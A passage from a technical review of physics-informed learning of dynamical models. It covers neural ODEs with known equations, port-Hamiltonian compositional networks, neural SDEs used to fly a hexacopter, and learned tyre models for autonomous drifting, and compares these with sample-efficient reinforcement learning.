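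Persistent excitation is another difficulty because, as Djeumou and Topcu acknowledge, it sometimes requires inputs that are poor for the task. A pilot close to the ground can safely try few of them. All four tests were simulated, so a failed experiment would have done no physical damage.

Djeumou and Topcu call the comparison with reinforcement learning unfair to their own algorithm because D4PG and SAC had vastly more data. It was also unfair to D4PG and SAC, which had neither the mass matrix nor the friction law. The comparison shows that physical knowledge can replace a great deal of data on these tasks, but like the DaTaControl tests, it does not isolate the value of the algorithm itself.

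### How much data reinforcement learning needs now

Ten million interactions was a generous budget even for the algorithms of 2021, and researchers now commonly use far fewer. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) uses the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of MuJoCo tasks that includes versions of Reacher, Swimmer and Cheetah. Its training runs last 500,000 steps on the easy and medium tasks and a million on the hard ones, which involve humanoids and a dog with 38 control inputs. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) also uses a million steps. An algorithm may reach a good score before the run ends.

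Much of the recent progress comes from algorithms that learn a model. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) plans with several learned models and averages their predictions, so that an error in one model is less likely to lead to a bad plan. It also averages over plans of different lengths, because prediction errors build up with each step. Across 28 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and 14 with humanoid robots, it matched the final performance of BMPC, a strong algorithm from 2025, with 57 per cent fewer steps.

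*WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) uses learned models to generate imaginary experience and gives less weight to predictions that vary widely. On 40 tasks, it learned from less data than strong competitors and ended up performing as well as or better than them, including those that learn without a model. Djeumou and Topcu's judgement that model-based algorithms generally perform worse is therefore out of date.

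Both methods estimate uncertainty from how much their models' predictions differ. Those predictions can agree and still be wrong, whereas Djeumou and Topcu's intervals are guaranteed to contain the true dynamics if the Lipschitz bounds and other side information are correct. But the learned models don't require Lipschitz bounds or a mass matrix.

A budget of 500,000 steps is a twentieth of what D4PG and SAC received, but 250 times the 2,000 data points used in each one-trial run. If the 57 per cent saving applied to that budget, 215,000 steps would remain. At 1,000 steps per episode, that would still require more than 200 restarts, and the damaged aircraft cannot restart at all.

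## Neural network models with physics built in

DaTaReach and DaTaControl compute intervals for the vector field rather than a single model. With more data, an engineer can instead train a neural network to represent the vector field, then integrate it with a numerical solver to predict future states. This combination is called a neural ODE. In *Neural Networks with Physics-Informed Architectures and Constraints for Dynamical Systems Modeling*, Djeumou, Neary and colleagues (2021) build side information into such models through the structure of the equations and through constraints on the network's outputs.

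### Known equations as a frame

The vector field takes the form

ẋ = F(x, u, g₁, …, g_d),

where F is a known function and a separate neural network represents each unknown term g. For example, F can contain the rule that position changes at a rate equal to velocity, leaving the networks to learn only the forces.

During training, the solver starts from a recorded state and predicts the next few states, which the algorithm compares with the recorded ones. The algorithm then calculates how each network weight affected the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This requires only recorded states and inputs, whereas DaTaControl also needs measured rates of change.

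Some facts, such as a symmetry or a limit on a force, do not fit into the structure of F. Djeumou and colleagues express these as equations Φ = 0 or inequalities Ψ ≤ 0 on the networks' outputs, and enforce them at many sampled states, where no measurements are needed. For instance, to check whether a force reverses when the state is mirrored, the algorithm only has to evaluate the network at a state and its mirror image.

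The simplest way to enforce a constraint is to add a penalty ρΦ² to the prediction error. However, a moderate penalty leaves some violation, and a very large one makes training difficult. The augmented Lagrangian method therefore adds a second term, λΦ. After each round of training, it adds 2ρΦ to λ and then increases ρ, by 50% in these experiments.

Suppose an output θ has an error of (θ − 1)² on noisy data, so the best fit is θ = 1, but a symmetry requires θ = 0. With ρ = 1 and λ = 0, the best compromise is θ = 0.5. The method then sets λ to 1 and ρ to 1.5, which lowers θ to 0.2, and the next round lowers it to about 0.06 with ρ at 2.25. A penalty alone would need a weight of about 15 to get that close. Each constraint has its own λ at each sampled state, and training stops when the total violation falls below a set tolerance.

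### A double pendulum and a robot

The first test was a simulated double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another. If φ₁ and φ₂ are the angles of the rods, the first angle accelerates at

φ̈₁ = (g₁ − α₁g₂)/(1 − α₁α₂),

and a similar equation holds for the second. Djeumou and colleagues gave the model these equations and the coupling terms α₁ and α₂, which depend on the rods' lengths and masses. The networks had to learn g₁ and g₂ from a single trajectory of three seconds, or 300 data points.

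A second version of the model also had four symmetry constraints, enforced at 10,000 sampled states. Both g₁ and g₂ change sign when the two angles do, and stay the same when the two velocities change sign, so a measurement at one state also gives information about three others. This matters because the training trajectory started with both angles at or below zero, while the ten test trajectories could start on either side and with velocities up to twice as high. The known equations made the predictions more accurate than those of a plain neural ODE. Adding the symmetries reduced the test error by roughly another factor of ten and the constraint violation by a factor of about 100.

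The main test used Fetch, a simulated robot with 143 state variables and 10 control inputs. Djeumou and colleagues supplied side information in stages, beginning with the relation between position and velocity. Next came the mass matrix, which Swimmer and Cheetah had also needed, and then the Jacobian matrix, which converts contact forces into their effects on the robot's parts. The last addition was Coulomb's friction law,

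F_n ≥ 0 and ‖F_t‖ ≤ μF_n,

where F_n is the force pressing the surfaces together, F_t the sideways force and μ the friction coefficient. (This is the standard form. The paper prints a version that any sideways force would satisfy, presumably because of a sign error.)

With side information, the prediction error was more than two orders of magnitude lower than that of a plain neural ODE trained on the same data. Between two models that both had the mass matrix and the Jacobian, adding the friction constraints reduced violations of the friction law by four orders of magnitude. The gain in prediction accuracy from adding the law was much smaller.

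Nothing guarantees that the constraints hold between the sampled states. For the double pendulum, 10,000 states would be enough for a grid with ten values of each of its four variables. Fetch had 60,000 states, but a grid with only two values of each of its 143 variables would need about 10⁴³. A training run took five to ten minutes on a desktop computer, which is too long for an aircraft in a dive. The experiments tested only predictions, and Djeumou and colleagues left control to later work.

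### Joining models of parts

An engineer who trains one network on a whole machine may have to start again when someone rearranges its parts. Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Compositional Learning of Dynamical System Models Using Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, train a network on each part separately and then join the results. They write each part as a port-Hamiltonian system, a model in terms of stored energy, energy loss, internal energy exchange and external inputs:

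ẋ = [J(x) − R(x)]∇H(x) + G(x)u.

H(x) is the energy stored in the state x, and ∇H(x) lists its slopes with respect to the state variables. J(x) describes how energy moves between these variables without loss. It is skew-symmetric, so swapping an entry's row and column reverses its sign. R(x) describes energy loss and is positive semidefinite, so zᵀR(x)z is never negative for any vector z. G(x) specifies how the inputs act on the state.

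This form limits how fast the energy can rise. Writing h for ∇H, the chain rule gives

dH/dt = hᵀẋ = hᵀJh − hᵀRh + hᵀGu.

The first term is zero because the entries of J cancel in pairs. The second can only lower the energy, and the third is the power supplied by the inputs, so the energy cannot rise faster than the inputs supply it.

Neary and Topcu use neural networks for H and, where necessary, for R and G. They write R as LLᵀ, so zᵀRz is the squared length of Lᵀz and can't be negative. The energy limit then holds for any network weights and at every state, unlike the friction law for Fetch. The limit applies to the learned energy function, though, which may differ from the true one.

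Their example is a mass on a spring with a damper. Its state is the spring's stretch Δq and the mass's momentum p, and its energy is H = p²/2m + kΔq²/2. The damping force is b times the cube of the velocity. With m = 1, k = 1.2 and b = 1.7, a stretch of 0.5 and a velocity of 1 give a spring force of 0.6 and a damping force of 1.7. Without an input, the energy falls at a rate of 1.7. An outside push of 2 in the direction of motion adds energy at a rate of 2 while the damper still removes it at 1.7, so the energy rises at a rate of 0.3.

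Suppose a second spring connects the first mass to a second mass with its own damper. The joint model adds the two energies and places the two parts' J, R and G matrices as blocks along the diagonals of larger matrices. This alone would describe two separate systems, so Neary and Topcu add a skew-symmetric coupling matrix C to the combined J. The second spring pulls on the first mass, and the first mass's motion changes that spring's stretch. C therefore has an entry of 1 in the row for p₁ and the column for Δq₂, an entry of −1 in the mirrored position, and zeros elsewhere. If the spring pulls with a force of 0.6 while the first mass moves at a velocity of 1, the mass gains energy at a rate of 0.6 and the spring loses it at the same rate.

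### Learning the coupling from four data points

If the coupling is unknown but constant, Neary and Topcu learn it from the joined system. Over a short time step Δt, the change in the state divided by Δt approximates ẋ. Moving the known terms of the model to one side gives

C∇H(xᵢ) ≈ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)/Δt − [J̃ − R(xᵢ)]∇H(xᵢ) − G(xᵢ)uᵢ,

where J̃ is the combined J before coupling. The models of the parts supply everything on the right except the measured states and inputs. (Neary and Topcu print the input term with a plus sign, which does not follow from their model.)

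C has 16 entries, but only four are unknown. The two blocks for interactions within each part are zero, and skew symmetry determines one of the remaining blocks from the other. Each data point provides four equations, one per state variable, but one is redundant because the power leaving one part must equal the power entering the other. Two suitable points would be enough with perfect models and measurements. Four points provide 16 equations, and the extra equations help average out errors.

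The joint model closely matched the true motion in simulation. But the four points were so effective only because Neary and Topcu had already trained each part's model on 100 trajectories of 500 time steps. The method saves data by reusing that training whenever the parts are connected in a new way. They demonstrated this on a chain of ten masses, using copies of the two trained models and a known coupling. Without further training, the joint model accurately predicted how energy travelled along the chain when a sinusoidal force shook one end.

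Neary and Topcu also prove a bound on the error in the joint model's rates of change. The bound is the sum of the errors in the individual parts, the errors in the coupling, and the errors in the slopes of the learned energies, multiplied by the strength of the coupling. Small errors in the rates can still accumulate over a long prediction.

The energy slopes appear separately because a model can predict a part's motion correctly in isolation and still have the wrong energy function. For example, ẋ = −x results from H = x²/2 with R = 1, but also from H = x² with R = 1/2. The two models predict the same motion in isolation, but when coupled to another part, the second has twice the effect. In the spring example, the known J restricts which combinations of H and R fit the motion.

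The method requires knowing J for each part in advance and measuring the full state. Neary and Topcu tested it only on small simulated systems and did not use the models to control anything.

### Electrical networks

Many systems have parts whose states constrain each other directly. In a circuit, for instance, the currents flowing into a junction must equal those flowing out at every moment. The port-Hamiltonian equation above cannot express such constraints. *Neural Port-Hamiltonian Differential Algebraic Equations for Compositional Learning of Electrical Networks* (Neary, Tsao and Topcu, 2024) extends the equation to include them. The matrices that describe the connections come from the wiring diagram, and neural networks learn how the components behave.

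Their algorithm makes predictions by differentiating the constraints, which turns the model into a neural ODE. Suppose a capacitor discharges through two equal resistors in series. The voltage w between the resistors is always half the capacitor's voltage v, so ẇ = v̇/2. The differentiated equation determines only how w changes, so if w starts 0.01 volts off, it stays 0.01 volts off. Training therefore also penalises violations of the original constraint.

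On a simulated nonlinear circuit, the model learned from 30 noisy trajectories and violated the circuit equations about a tenth as much as a plain neural ODE. Neary and colleagues then joined ten models of generating units into a simulated power grid, with 45 lines connecting every pair. They used known equations for the lines and no data from the whole grid. The prediction errors were about as small as those for a single unit. The method requires known wiring, and learning the wiring from data remains future work.

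### A hexacopter with three minutes of data

None of these models estimates its own uncertainty. Djeumou, Neary and Topcu (2023), in *How to Learn and Generalize From Three Minutes of Data*, add this with a neural stochastic differential equation (neural SDE):

dx = f(x, u)dt + Σ(x, u)dW.

The drift f combines known physics with neural networks, as before. The second term adds random disturbances whose size depends on Σ. Solving the equation many times gives a spread of possible trajectories.

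Training for accurate predictions alone could shrink Σ to zero, so Djeumou and colleagues train Σ to be smallest at the recorded states and inputs and to grow with distance from them, up to a maximum the engineer chooses.

They tested the method on a real hexacopter, a drone with six rotors. A person flew it by remote control for 203 seconds while a computer recorded the state and motor commands 100 times a second. The model contained the equations of rigid-body motion and learned the mass, the resistance to rotation, the thrust of the motors and the remaining aerodynamic effects. A receding-horizon controller then used the model to fly the hexacopter in a figure of eight.

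The hexacopter stayed within about 15 centimetres of the planned path on average (root mean square), at speeds up to 3.6 metres per second and tilts up to 32 degrees. Djeumou and colleagues report maxima of 2.7 metres per second and 23 degrees in the training data, so the increase was about a third in speed and 40 per cent in tilt, although they describe the test values as nearly twice the training maximum. The test still took the model well outside its data, since 95 per cent of the recorded flight was slower than 1.71 metres per second. Cameras tracked the hexacopter throughout, so the controller had much better position measurements than it would usually have outdoors.

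Simulations suggest that the physics accounts for much of the accuracy. On a mass with a spring and damper, a neural ODE with the same known physics was nearly as accurate as the neural SDE. An ensemble of five networks without this knowledge was at least ten times less accurate near the training data. In another simulation, where a cart had to swing a pendulum upright, a controller trained inside the neural SDE matched one trained directly on the simulator, using 20,000 interactions instead of 600,000. When the recorded data covered fewer situations, it matched that performance only after the researchers also specified that the input acts linearly.

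### Drifting cars

Drifting is a harder test for a model, because the rear tyres slide while the driver steers against the turn. A tyre's force first rises as it slips, then peaks and falls. Djeumou, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models*, represent this with the curve

F(z) = a₁ + a₂e^(−a₃|z|) tanh(a₄(z − a₅)),

where z measures the slip. A neural network chooses the five coefficients from quantities such as the car's speed and turning rate. The formula builds in the rise and fall, and training penalises peak forces that conflict with a rough estimate of the available friction.

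They tested the model on a modified Toyota Supra, replacing the standard tyre formula in an existing controller. The first model used about an hour of driving data, collected over three months. For another test, they put different rear tyres on the car and trained a model on about three minutes of manual driving by a safety driver. Training took less than 15 seconds on a laptop. On a figure of eight, the average sideways error was 0.27 metres with this model and 2.02 metres with the standard formula, which the researchers had not refitted to the new tyres. The run with the standard formula ended early because the safety driver was uncomfortable with the error. With the original tyres, the average error was 0.40 metres for the learned model and 1.77 metres for the standard formula.

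These tests assumed no driving or braking force at the front wheels. Broadbent, Weber and colleagues later included front braking on another full-size car in *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting* (2024). With front braking, the car tracked the path significantly better using their neural network than using a physics-based tyre model.

### Estimated uncertainty and guaranteed bounds

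The spread predicted by a neural SDE is a statistical estimate, so even a perfectly calibrated 95 per cent range will miss one state in twenty. DaTaReach's sets contain every possible state if their assumptions hold, whereas a neural SDE's spread can be too narrow even when all its assumptions hold. For the hexacopter, the researchers set the maximum size of the disturbances by overestimating the sensor noise. This maximum does not limit the error in the aerodynamic model.

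The spread also depends only on the state and input. If the machine changes, the model's predictions can be wrong while the spread stays small, even in situations that its data cover well. *Reference-Free Formula Drift with Reinforcement Learning* (Djeumou, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) provides an example. Working at the Toyota Research Institute without Topcu, the team used neural SDEs as simulators to train drifting controllers with reinforcement learning. The neural SDEs were trained on 17 drives in a Supra and 21 in a Lexus, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds. The controllers then drove the real cars without further training and passed target points with average errors of about 10 to 39 centimetres.

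When the researchers trained a controller for a Lexus with data from one type of tyre and tested it on another, the car often spun out or left the track. With a controller trained on data from both types, the car did neither. DaTaReach would also go wrong if it used data from before a change of tyres.

*Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) handles differences between simulation and reality by randomly varying the tyre properties during training. In *One Model to Drift Them All* (2025), Djeumou, Lew and colleagues instead adapt the vehicle model while the car is driving. They train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate parameters that fit a physics-based vehicle model to the latest measurements. A single diffusion model controlled both the Supra and the Lexus with different tyres and in varying road conditions. It matched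 models specialised for each task and did better than them in conditions the training data had not covered.
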